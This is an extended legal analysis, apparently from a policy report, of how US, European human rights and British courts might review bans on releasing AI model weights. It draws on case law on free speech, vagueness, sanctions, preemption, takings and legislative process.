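Courts are more willing to enforce procedures that the Constitution itself sets out. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court considered whether a law violated the constitutional requirement that bills to raise revenue begin in the House, but decided that the requirement did not cover that law. A ban on releasing weights would not normally be a revenue bill.

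State law gives challengers more grounds to contest a ban. Many state constitutions limit each bill to one subject, and some state courts do not follow the enrolled bill rule. Kentucky's highest court abandoned it in 1980. If a state legislature put a weights ban in a large bill about roads and schools, a court might strike down the ban for violating the single-subject limit before considering free speech.

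### Whether state legislatures get the same deference

Kennedy's reasons in *Turner* for deferring to Congress apply only partly to state legislatures. They can hold hearings and question experts, which judges cannot easily do, but many meet for only part of the year and have small staffs. Kennedy also relied on Congress's authority to make nationwide policy, which states lack. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court rejected California's reliance on *Turner* because of the kind of law the state was defending, and did not say that only Congress can claim this deference.

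Lower courts have sometimes extended this deference to state legislatures. In *Kachalsky v. County of Westchester* (2012), the Second Circuit cited *Turner* when it deferred to New York's legislature on handgun permits. The Supreme Court later rejected that approach to gun laws, but for reasons specific to the Second Amendment.

A state can defend a restriction on speech without a full legislative record. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld limits on campaign contributions although Missouri did not preserve its legislative history. The evidence included a state senator's sworn statement and newspaper reports. The Court said that the amount of evidence a government needs depends on how novel and plausible its justification is. Voters had worried about corruption for generations, so Missouri needed little. The fear that someone will use published weights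 to cause a catastrophe is much newer, so a state would probably need more evidence to defend a ban on releasing them.

States can also rely on evidence gathered elsewhere. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let a small city use Seattle's experience to justify restricting the location of adult cinemas. A state could likewise cite the British and American tests of Kimi K3 without building its own testing institute. It would still have to show that those tests were relevant to the models it banned and explain what a ban in one state could achieve when people elsewhere could publish the same files.

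### How secret evidence should count

Some of the best evidence for a weights ban might be secret. A precise account of how a model helped an expert enhance a pathogen could be almost as dangerous as the model itself. Officials might also want to conceal what they knew about a foreign laboratory or a weakness in American networks.

In *TikTok*, the government submitted classified evidence that the challengers and their lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court based its decision on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch approved, because people normally have a right to see the evidence against them so they can rebut it. He suggested that Congress or the committee that writes court rules might find a fair way to use such evidence. The Court did not forbid classified evidence in future speech cases, but a government lawyer could hardly count on a court considering it.

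Judges can also see secret material when a group challenges its designation as a foreign terrorist organisation. Federal law lets the government show the court classified evidence in private, and the D.C. Circuit has accepted this procedure. In a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group, however, the D.C. Circuit said it had never decided whether a designation could depend critically on evidence the group had not seen. It also required the State Department to give the group a chance to answer the unclassified evidence.

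Congress could write a similar procedure into a weights law, perhaps allowing lawyers with security clearance to represent the developer. It would be safer to ensure that the public evidence was sufficient by itself. The joint report on Kimi K3 gave the model's scores on simulated attacks without explaining how to carry them out. A court could weigh that sort of summary, and the developer could hire its own experts to dispute it.

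Secrecy can also weaken the legislative record. The House committee that approved the TikTok bill 50–0 had first heard from officials in private, so its members may have had better reasons than they could give in public. A judge who considers only the public record then sees a weaker case than the legislators did. Sponsors of a weights ban should therefore get the main test results declassified before the vote. The government has not always released AI test results promptly. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department's testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months.

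### Whether process should matter more

Some scholars think American courts should pay more attention to how legislatures make laws. The modern debate began with a 1976 article, *Due Process of Lawmaking*, by Hans Linde, a law professor who later served on Oregon's Supreme Court. Linde thought judges should focus more on whether lawmakers had followed the rules for making laws and less on whether the result seemed rational. Coenen (2002), in *The Rehnquist Court, Structural Due Process, and Semisubstantive Constitutional Review*, recounts that Linde was also interested in whether missing findings should affect a law's validity.

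On Linde's view, a due process challenge to a ban on releasing weights would fail if Congress had followed the rules, however poor the debate. But he did not think good procedure could excuse a restriction on speech. As a judge, he wrote the opinion in *State v. Robertson* (1982), which held that Oregon's constitution forbids laws aimed at the substance of communication, apart from some historical exceptions. If an Oregon court decided that a state ban on weights was such a law, it would strike the ban down no matter how many hearings the legislature had held.

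The Harvard professor Laurence Tribe developed a broader theory, "structural due process". According to Coenen, one of Tribe's examples was *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), about a Civil Service Commission rule that kept noncitizens out of most federal jobs. The government defended the rule partly on foreign-policy grounds. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because foreign policy was the business of Congress and the president, not of an agency that managed hiring. President Gerald Ford reimposed the restriction by executive order a few months later. A court that followed this approach might strike down a weights ban that an agency adopted for reasons outside its remit, but uphold the same ban if Congress enacted it.

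*Semiprocedural judicial review* (Bar-Siman-Tov 2012) examines an approach in which judges consider the lawmaking process while reviewing the substance of a law. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, the paper draws on courts in several countries. A judge reviewing a ban on releasing weights would ask whether Congress had heard from researchers and considered a testing rule, and would use the answers in deciding whether the ban was necessary. *Sable* comes close to this approach, which lets a court reject a poorly supported ban without saying that no legislature could ever pass one.

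The traditional objection is that courts should not inspect the internal workings of an equal branch of government. Gardbaum, in *Comparative political process theory II*, calls this a separation-of-powers objection and offers an answer to it. In an earlier article, Bar-Siman-Tov found the resistance puzzling because American judges are willing to strike down the laws themselves, which is surely a greater intrusion.

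Philip Frickey and Steven Smith made a more practical criticism in 2002. They argued that judges who expect Congress to deliberate like a court or an agency misunderstand how it works. Members learn from staff, lobbyists and colleagues as well as from hearings, and they reach agreement through bargaining, so a written record captures only part of how they decide. If courts demanded a better record, committees could produce one by inviting friendly witnesses and writing longer findings, without thinking any harder about the law.

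This criticism is especially strong when a danger appears suddenly. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, which was too little time for Congress to hold serious hearings. If courts insisted on a full record, Congress would find it hard to legislate about the releases that worry officials most. Congress could pass a short ban that expires unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Under current case law, judges would give Congress no formal credit for this approach, but any renewal would rest on newer evidence.

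## Other constitutional and statutory objections in the United States

A challenger who cannot show that releasing weights is speech can raise other objections, whose strength depends mostly on who imposed the ban. Vagueness can defeat a criminal ban passed by Congress or a state. An exemption in sanctions law is a strong objection to a ban imposed by a president but useless against one passed by Congress. The Commerce Clause and federal preemption matter only if a state imposed the ban. Objections based on unequal treatment and lost property are the weakest.

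### Vague definitions

Due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough that people of ordinary intelligence can understand what it forbids and officials cannot enforce it arbitrarily. In the New Jersey gun-file case, Defense Distributed objected to the words "may be used to program" a 3D printer. It argued that a file one programmer could use might be useless to another, so a publisher could not know which files the law covered.

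Krause rejected this argument for the Third Circuit. The statute covers only certain kinds of digital design file, which excludes most existing code, and only those that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. Whether a file can do so is a question of fact and does not depend on the skill of the person who has it. Krause relied on *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which the Supreme Court said that a law is vague if it is unclear what fact the prosecution must prove, not if that fact is sometimes hard to prove.

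A compute threshold would easily pass this test, because a developer can count the operations. The FRONTIER Act specifies that a developer must include in that count the computation it used to fine-tune an earlier model.

A statute might instead ban the release of any model "capable of materially assisting" someone to make a biological weapon. A gun file either programs the printer or it doesn't, but a model's usefulness depends on who is asking, how they ask and whether they have retrained it. The word "materially" adds a question of degree, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the mixed results of the 2025 laboratory trial showed material assistance.

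Against a vagueness challenge, the government would cite *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court found the terms "training" and "expert advice or assistance" clear enough as applied to the people challenging them. The challenger would cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that involve "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done. A prosecution for releasing weights might begin before anyone had misused the model, so a jury might similarly have to imagine a typical user. Prosecutors could reply that the jury would have test results for the actual model. That reply would be much stronger if the statute specified the test and the maximum score.

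The Sanders-Casar bill is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge because its sponsors' published definition of superintelligence does not specify which humans a system must match or on how many tasks. The 20-year maximum sentence further weakens the government's position, since courts expect more precision from criminal laws than from civil ones. They are stricter still when a vague law might deter protected speech.

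The FRONTIER Act's emergency power largely avoids the problem. No one can violate it until the Secretary of Commerce has served an order describing the restrictions, so the developer knows what is prohibited.

A careful legislative process helps a ban survive a vagueness challenge only if it produces clearer wording. Experts at a hearing might persuade Congress to name a test, or to punish only developers who knew that their model had failed it. Even if a challenge succeeds, the developer's relief may be temporary, because the legislature can rewrite the definition.

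### Sanctions and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict transactions involving foreign countries and their nationals. Most American sanctions are based on it, as are the supply-chain powers that the Commerce Department considered using against Chinese open models. Under an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, the president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

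The best authority comes from the first attempt to ban TikTok. President Trump used the Act against the app in 2020, and federal judges in Washington, D.C., and Philadelphia suspended the restrictions because they would at least indirectly regulate the videos and other material that users exchanged. President Biden revoked the orders in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the exemption. The exemption did not prevent Congress from passing its own TikTok law in 2024, because it limits a power that Congress delegated to the president. Congress can legislate separately or repeal the exemption.

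An American who wanted to download Kimi K3 despite a presidential order would have to show that weights are informational materials. A file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense, and the exemption for informational materials does not expressly require them to communicate an idea. The argument might therefore succeed even in a court that had rejected a First Amendment claim. The government would answer that weights are a working product, more like a machine than a film. Legion LegalTech raised the issue in its suit over Fable 5 but dropped the case before a judge ruled.

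In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had done business in Iran with his own software. The court accepted a Treasury rule that the exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only materials already "fully created and in existence". Published weights would meet that condition, but a contract to fine-tune a model for a foreign customer would not. The court also deferred to the Treasury's reading of the statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

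The exemption is less useful to an American developer who wants to send weights abroad, because it does not protect exports that the government controls under certain other laws to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. It has no equivalent exception for imports, so the person downloading Kimi K3 would have the better case.

A challenger might also argue that the president can block only property in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury could not sanction certain cryptocurrency software because nobody could own or control it. Moonshot, however, attaches licence conditions to its weights, which suggests that it still has an interest in them.

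### State bans and interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade excessively, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Since a file posted online anywhere is available in every state, a developer would argue that one state's ban sets the rule for the whole country.

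*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument much harder to make. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Most of the farmers affected were in other states, and they complained that California was regulating them. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to presume that a law is invalid because it has effects elsewhere. A majority also upheld the dismissal of the farmers' suit, for differing reasons.

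A state ban is therefore safest if it covers only distribution to people in the state, as New Jersey's gun-file law does. Krause notes that Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. A site that hosts model weights could do something similar. Defense Distributed made a Commerce Clause claim in the trial court but did not pursue it on appeal, so the Third Circuit did not decide it.

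If a state instead barred anyone from posting weights anywhere online, it would be regulating publishers and readers with no connection to the state. *Ross* still allows challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions in other states. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on indecent online material partly for this reason, and some appeals courts later reasoned similarly. Those decisions are now weaker precedents because they relied in part on a broader rule against extraterritorial effects that *Ross* rejected.

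A challenger can also argue that the burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. This claim is difficult to win, but one state's weights ban might be unusually vulnerable because its residents could still suffer an attack by someone who downloaded the file elsewhere. The state could point to a real benefit if legislative hearings had shown that limiting local access would prevent particular harms. Congress would not need that evidence to answer a Commerce Clause claim, because the restriction on burdening interstate trade applies only to states.

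xAI tried both arguments against Colorado's 2024 AI Act. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company objected that the Act applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the system was developed. Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026 before any court ruled.

### Federal preemption

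Congress can also override state law, either expressly or by creating a federal scheme that the state law obstructs, but a president cannot do so alone. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue over state AI laws. Creating the task force did not displace any state law, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains.

In another attempt, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws like Colorado's original Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC denied that the Commission had this authority. By late November neither the task force nor the Commission's theory had produced a court ruling.

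According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the Justice Department has also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI "nudification" technology. The challenge relies on the First Amendment, not preemption. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused a preliminary injunction in September mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing. xAI has appealed, but the ruling gives developers a reason to challenge a state weights ban soon after it passes.

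Congress has not agreed on a preemption law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have barred states from regulating model development for three years. According to CNA, the bar would have covered state requirements to test models before release, so a state licensing rule for weights would probably have been invalid.

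The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Its July text (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026, posted by Rep. Trahan's office) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing provision mentions requirements to obtain approval before releasing a model, so it would probably override a state licensing rule aimed at catastrophic risk. It does not mention flat bans, so a developer challenging one would have to argue that the ban obstructs a federal scheme that allows release unless the Secretary intervenes. The state would reply that Congress chose to restrict states in only those three areas.

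The bill's restriction on states protects entities that build, train or own models, so a state might still be able to punish a website that only hosts them. The bill also preserves state laws protecting minors from AI, including rules on sexually explicit content. A state could probably rely on that provision to copy Britain's offence covering tools made to create child sexual abuse images.

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says that the clause is aimed at laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 and similar statutes in New York and Illinois. But in November Trahan proposed to preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one. A state weights ban would be much more likely to survive under that version. Its full text was not yet available in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One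 AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January.

Existing federal law could preempt a state ban on Chinese models even if none of these bills passes. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business in Burma, because it interfered with the flexible powers over Burma sanctions that Congress had given the president. A challenger would need to identify a similar conflict with federal policy on China. Preemption depends on what Congress enacted and intended, regardless of how carefully Congress or the state deliberated.

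### State right-to-compute laws

In Montana, a challenger could also rely on the state legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Act requires restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe rights to property and free expression. This test is close to strict scrutiny. The Act defines computational resources to include algorithms, machine learning and tools for disseminating information, so the term plausibly covers weights. A challenger might still have to show that publishing weights is a use of the resource and that the ban infringes one of those rights.

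The Act binds state and local government, not Congress, and says it does not override federal law. It would be most useful for challenging a restriction imposed by a city or state agency. Montana's legislature could amend the Act or pass a later, more specific ban on releasing weights. A challenger would then have to rely on the state constitution, which the Act cites as the source of the right, and a court would not have to accept the legislature's interpretation of that constitution.

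The Act requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary", so a good record would help a city or agency defend one. The Act also lists some interests that count as compelling, such as preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. It does not list biological weapons or cyberattacks, but the list is not exhaustive.

The law has already affected a separate dispute over data centres. Local officials said it was limiting their power to regulate the centres, according to *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026).

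Other states have been slow to follow. New Hampshire's bill went to "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reports that an Idaho measure failed in committee and that South Dakota was considering one. In March 2026, bills were pending in Ohio and South Carolina, according to *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) by the Mackinac Center, which supports such laws.

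### Laws that name companies or countries

If a ban named Moonshot, the company might challenge it as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes an identifiable person without a trial. The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing one. The challenger must show that the law singles it out and that the burden is a punishment rather than a precaution.

Companies occasionally win such cases. After an outage at a nuclear plant, New York prohibited the utility Consolidated Edison from charging customers for the resulting costs. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), the Second Circuit held that the legislature had unlawfully punished the company for its past conduct.

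The government has had more success when it relied on national security. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit upheld a law barring federal agencies from using the Russian company's software, because Congress was trying to protect government computers. The same court rejected TikTok's attainder claim in 2024, and the Supreme Court later reviewed only the First Amendment claim.

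Judges look in the legislative record for evidence that lawmakers meant to punish. If Congress banned Moonshot's weights to punish the company for its alleged distillation of American models, Moonshot would have a plausible argument. Evidence of a security flaw in the weights would support the view that the ban was a precaution, and a few angry speeches would not usually outweigh it. As with a First Amendment claim, Moonshot might have to sue through an American subsidiary.

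Equal protection is a weaker objection, because a law faces only rational basis review unless it uses a suspect classification such as race or burdens a fundamental right. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable rules, the Supreme Court said that a legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". Under that standard, Congress could regulate large models before small ones, or Chinese models before French ones, without holding a hearing. Mark and Scher also think restrictions on releasing models are unlikely to raise an equal protection problem.

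The answer could change if a state barred Chinese citizens living there from publishing models. States usually need a compelling reason to discriminate against lawful residents for not being American citizens, though courts give Congress more latitude over immigration and foreign affairs.

### The value of a trained model

A developer might seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, arguing that a ban had destroyed an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. The amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. Weights may well be property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. But a ban on publishing weights would leave their secrecy intact.

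Under a release ban, the developer could still run the model and sell access to it. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when federal law prohibited the sale of eagle feathers, because the owners could keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to see them. Courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A company that had trained a model specifically for open release might have a better claim than one that already sold access, but it would need evidence that it could not recover much of the model's value by hosting it.

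A law that made a developer destroy its only copy would be harder to defend, but compensation would still be uncertain. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit rejected a takings claim by owners of bump stocks and similar devices, which make guns fire faster, after Maryland banned possession of them. A short suspension under the FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building was not automatically a taking.

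Hearings would do little to defeat a takings claim, but advance warning might, because a company that began training after Congress announced a ban could hardly say it had expected to publish the weights. A developer that won would normally receive compensation, not permission to release the model.

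## How the European Court of Human Rights and British courts weigh the legislative process

American courts treat a good legislative record as evidence for a law. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes goes further and gives a state more latitude because its parliament debated a ban carefully. British courts apply the same rights but are reluctant to judge the quality of a debate in Parliament. British courts and the European court might therefore review a British ban on releasing model weights differently.

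The Strasbourg court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states. It is not an EU court, and Britain is still subject to it. Seven judges hear most of the significant cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears the most important ones.

### Article 10 and the margin of appreciation

Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", including across borders, from state interference. People and companies of any nationality have this right. Someone in Britain who wanted to download Kimi K3 could rely on the right to receive information.

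A state may restrict the freedom only for certain purposes, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. A government defending a weights ban could easily name one of these. The restriction must also have a sufficiently clear basis in law. A ban on "superintelligence" could fail this condition if it did not define the term well. Finally, the restriction must be "necessary in a democratic society", and most cases depend on this condition.

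In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights restated its test for whether a restriction is necessary. The restriction must meet a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to its aim. The state's reasons must be relevant and sufficient, and its authorities must have assessed the facts acceptably.

The European Court of Human Rights varies the margin of appreciation, the latitude it leaves to national authorities, rather than choosing between fixed levels of scrutiny as American courts do. The margin is narrow when a state restricts debate on matters of public interest, especially by journalists or campaign groups. It is usually wider for commercial expression and can widen when European states disagree about how to regulate something.

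A university laboratory that published a model so that others could check its safety research would have a good argument for a narrow margin, and a stronger one than a company that released weights to advertise a paid service. No European country appears to have a general ban on open weights, and both sides could use this. The government could say that the subject is too new for any consensus, while the challenger could ask why only this country needs a ban.

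### Whether publishing weights imparts information

Neither the Strasbourg court nor a British court appears to have decided whether model weights are "information" under Article 10. Older cases suggest that a developer would find it easier to show that Article 10 covers weights than that the First Amendment does.

In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to receive television programmes from a Soviet satellite to demonstrate its dishes at a trade fair. The court held that Article 10 covers the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as the content. In *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013), it accepted that the criminal convictions of two men behind the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay interfered with their freedom of expression, because the site gave other people a means to exchange information.

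A developer could argue that a language model also gives other people a means of receiving information. The government would reply that a satellite dish or a file-sharing site carries material that somebody has already produced, whereas a model generates new material. That distinction might persuade a court, especially if the model designs proteins.

But Article 10 coverage would not help the developer much. The men behind The Pirate Bay had it and still lost, because Sweden had good reasons to protect copyright and the shared files did not deserve the protection given to political debate. A court could similarly accept that Article 10 applies to model weights but decide that publishing them matters little compared with public safety.

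The Strasbourg court also examines prior restraints with special care. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), two newspapers challenged injunctions that barred them from reporting allegations by Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer. By 14 votes to 10, the court accepted the injunctions for the period before Wright's memoir came out in the United States. It held unanimously that keeping them in force afterwards violated Article 10, since the information was no longer secret. A developer could cite that ruling if an equally capable model were already available from a Chinese website.

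The judgment would help a challenger more against an order stopping one release than against a general ban. In *Animal Defenders*, the majority distinguished a prior restraint on an individual act of expression from a "general measure", which applies to a whole class of cases regardless of their individual facts. A refusal to license one model looks like a prior restraint, while a statute banning every model above a compute threshold looks like a general measure.

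### The ban on political advertising

Animal Defenders International, a campaign group, wanted to show a television advertisement about the mistreatment of primates. Nobody thought the advertisement was offensive, but the Communications Act 2003 banned political advertising on television and radio. Its definition of "political" included advertisements from groups that mainly campaigned to change the law. The group lost in the High Court and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

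Animal Defenders International had a strong precedent when it went to Strasbourg. In *VgT v. Switzerland* (2001), the court had ruled that Switzerland violated the Convention by applying a similar ban to another animal protection group. The Grand Chamber nevertheless upheld the British ban by nine votes to eight.

The majority began with the reasons for the legislation rather than the group's own circumstances. It said the quality of the parliamentary and judicial review of the ban's necessity was "of particular importance", including for the margin of appreciation. It then noted that an official committee had reviewed the ban in 1998. After the Swiss ruling, two parliamentary committees, the broadcasting regulator and the Electoral Commission considered whether Britain could keep the ban, and all supported the ban. The government explained its reasons repeatedly and disclosed its legal advice.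 Parliament then passed the Act without a dissenting vote.

Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a minister introducing a government bill must tell Parliament either that the bill is compatible with Convention rights or that the minister cannot say so but the government wants to proceed anyway. The minister responsible for the advertising ban made the second kind of statement. Admitting the legal risk seems to have helped the government, because it led Parliament to examine closely whether the ban was compatible with those rights.

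The British courts had also examined the ban in detail, and every judge had found it proportionate. The majority gave "considerable weight" to both reviews. It added that the central question was whether Parliament had acted within its margin of appreciation, not whether milder rules were possible. It also said that a ban's effect on one applicant would matter less if the general case for the ban was more convincing.

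This reasoning would greatly help a government defend a compute threshold. The government could concede that the ban covered some harmless models and still argue that Parliament had good reasons to prefer a simple rule. If parliamentary committees had heard from researchers, considered licensing and explained why it would not work, the government could ask the Strasbourg court to give the committees' conclusions considerable weight.

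The comparison has limits because the advertising ban applied only to paid political advertisements on television and radio, so the group could publish the same film online. Under a weights ban, a developer could still offer access to a hosted model, but a researcher who needed to examine the weights would have no good substitute.

The majority also accepted that officials would struggle to decide case by case which campaign groups should be allowed to advertise. Their decisions might lead to litigation and accusations of bias, and rich donors could hide behind new groups. Models are easier to assess individually, as the quick tests of Kimi K3 showed, so a government would need to explain why Parliament could not rely on testing instead of banning every large model.

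The eight dissenters wrote two opinions. Five of them thought the majority had given "excessive importance" to the process. They said a thorough debate might help the court understand why a country needed a restriction, but could not change the standard the restriction had to meet. They objected that the court now considered an almost identical ban unnecessary in Switzerland but necessary in Britain. They also objected that the ban, which was supposed to stop rich groups from dominating the airwaves, did so by keeping small groups off them too.

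Judge Françoise Tulkens, writing for the other three, examined the record more closely. She found that Parliament and the courts had dismissed milder options in general terms, as potentially "difficult" to apply, and that the government could not point to any expert report on whether a narrower ban would work. A challenger could make the same criticism of a weights ban if its supporters had discussed testing at length without commissioning a study of it.

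Ó Fathaigh, in *Political Advertising Bans and Freedom of Expression*, also describes the majority as abandoning the court's earlier strict scrutiny of such bans. Voorhoof (2013), in *European Court of Human Rights*, calls the judgment controversial. Because the majority was only one vote, a later Grand Chamber could read the judgment narrowly.

### When Parliament has not debated a ban

In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), a poor legislative record counted against the state. John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged a British law that barred convicted prisoners from voting, with a few exceptions. The Grand Chamber held, by 12 votes to five, that the ban violated the right to free elections.

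The court saw no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the competing interests or assessed whether a blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners was proportionate. By changing the law in 2000 to let unconvicted prisoners vote, Parliament implied that it still wanted to exclude convicted ones. But its members had not substantively debated whether the exclusion was justified under modern human rights standards. The British courts had not assessed its proportionality either, because they regarded the matter as one for Parliament.

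Britain lost because of the law's breadth as well as the lack of debate. The court called the law a "blunt instrument" because it applied to everyone in prison after conviction, whether the sentence was for one day or for life. It held that such an indiscriminate restriction fell outside any acceptable margin of appreciation. Five dissenting judges replied that it was not for the court to tell legislatures how to do their work.

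A compute threshold that Parliament added to a bill late at night would resemble this law in both respects. It would apply to every large model regardless of its abilities, and nobody would have explained why. But the challenge would concern Article 10 rather than the right to vote, and it is on voting rights that states generally have a wide margin of appreciation.

The later history suggests that a government will find it hard to repair a bad legislative record after losing a case. In February 2011 the House of Commons debated prisoner voting and supported the existing ban by 234 votes to 22. The motion mentioned the Strasbourg court's complaint about the lack of debate. But the court went on finding violations for elections up to 2017, because the law had not changed. In 2018 the committee of governments that supervises compliance with the court's judgments accepted administrative changes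 in place of a new law. These changes let prisoners on temporary release vote, and ministers had expected them to affect up to 100 people at a time.

The court finally ruled for Britain in *Hora v. the United Kingdom* (2025). Michael Hora, a repeat rapist serving an indefinite sentence, had been unable to vote in the 2019 general election. The court declined to review the law in the abstract and found that excluding him was proportionate. It considered the years of consultation and debate since 2005 "of some importance", mainly because they showed that Parliament would still exclude serious offenders if it changed the law.

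Graham (2025), in *Hora v the United Kingdom*, argues that the *Hora* ruling does not overrule *Hirst*, since a prisoner serving a short sentence for a minor offence might still win. If the court took the same approach to a weights ban, the choice of applicant would matter a great deal. A developer whose model had failed a biological weapons test would be in a position like Hora's, so a university with a large but harmless model would be a much better applicant.

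The court might not take that approach. In *Animal Defenders* it focused on the general rule, while *Hora* came after a twenty-year dispute and concerned a right on which states have a wide margin of appreciation. The court has not said how the two approaches fit together in a case about expression.

### Ritual slaughter and the purchase of sex

Two judgments from 2024 show that the European Court of Human Rights still gives credit for careful legislation. In *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium*, Muslim and Jewish applicants challenged decrees in Flanders and Wallonia that required slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. For ritual slaughter, the decrees allowed reversible stunning, which does not itself kill the animal. The applicants argued that this still violated their religious freedom. Seven judges unanimously found no violation, according to the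 court's *Ban on ritual slaughter of animals without prior stunning* (2024).

The regional parliaments had consulted religious groups, vets and animal welfare organisations, and looked for a compromise. The EU's Court of Justice and Belgium's Constitutional Court had then reviewed the legislation. *Prohibition of religious slaughter in Executief van de Moslims van België* (Ní Chinnéide and Van de Graaf, 2024) treats the judgment as an example of process-based review, in which the quality of a legislature's deliberation affects how closely a court examines the resulting law.

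Besides having a good record, the Belgian legislators had softened the rule for the people it affected most. In a weights ban, the equivalent might be an exception that let qualified researchers obtain the weights under secure conditions. A parliament that consulted those researchers but made no concession to them would have a weaker case.

*M.A. and Others v. France* concerned a 2016 law that made it a crime to pay for sex. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *When Ideology Trumps Rights*, 261 sex workers brought the case, arguing that criminalising their clients violated their right to private life. The court ruled unanimously for France. It allowed France a wide margin of appreciation because European countries disagree about prostitution, and it noted that the French parliament had carefully examined all aspects of the scheme.

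But the judges also said France must keep the law under review and be ready to adjust it as its effects became clearer. That condition would matter more for AI, because evidence about particular models goes out of date quickly.

Neither case involved freedom of expression, and the French law raised a moral question on which the court is particularly reluctant to overrule a parliament. Whether open weights are dangerous is more a question of fact. A government could argue that its parliament was better placed than seven judges to assess the technical evidence, but a challenger could ask the judges to check whether the evidence supported the ban.

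### The four questions in British courts

The Human Rights Act lets people rely on Convention rights in British courts, so a challenge to a British ban would normally begin there. The leading statement of the proportionality test comes from *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), in the UK Supreme Court. The judges ask:

- whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right;
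- whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim;
- whether a less intrusive measure could have been used;
- whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

The majority required an "exacting analysis" of the government's factual case, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2013). Lord Reed, who dissented on the result, worded the third question more carefully, asking whether a milder measure would work "without unacceptably compromising" the aim (quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013). Under his wording, a testing rule that missed half of the dangerous models would not count as an alternative to a ban.

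The third question also makes British review potentially stricter than the Strasbourg majority's review of the advertising ban. The majority did not ask whether Parliament should have adopted milder rules. A British judge has to consider such rules, but may give Parliament's view great weight.

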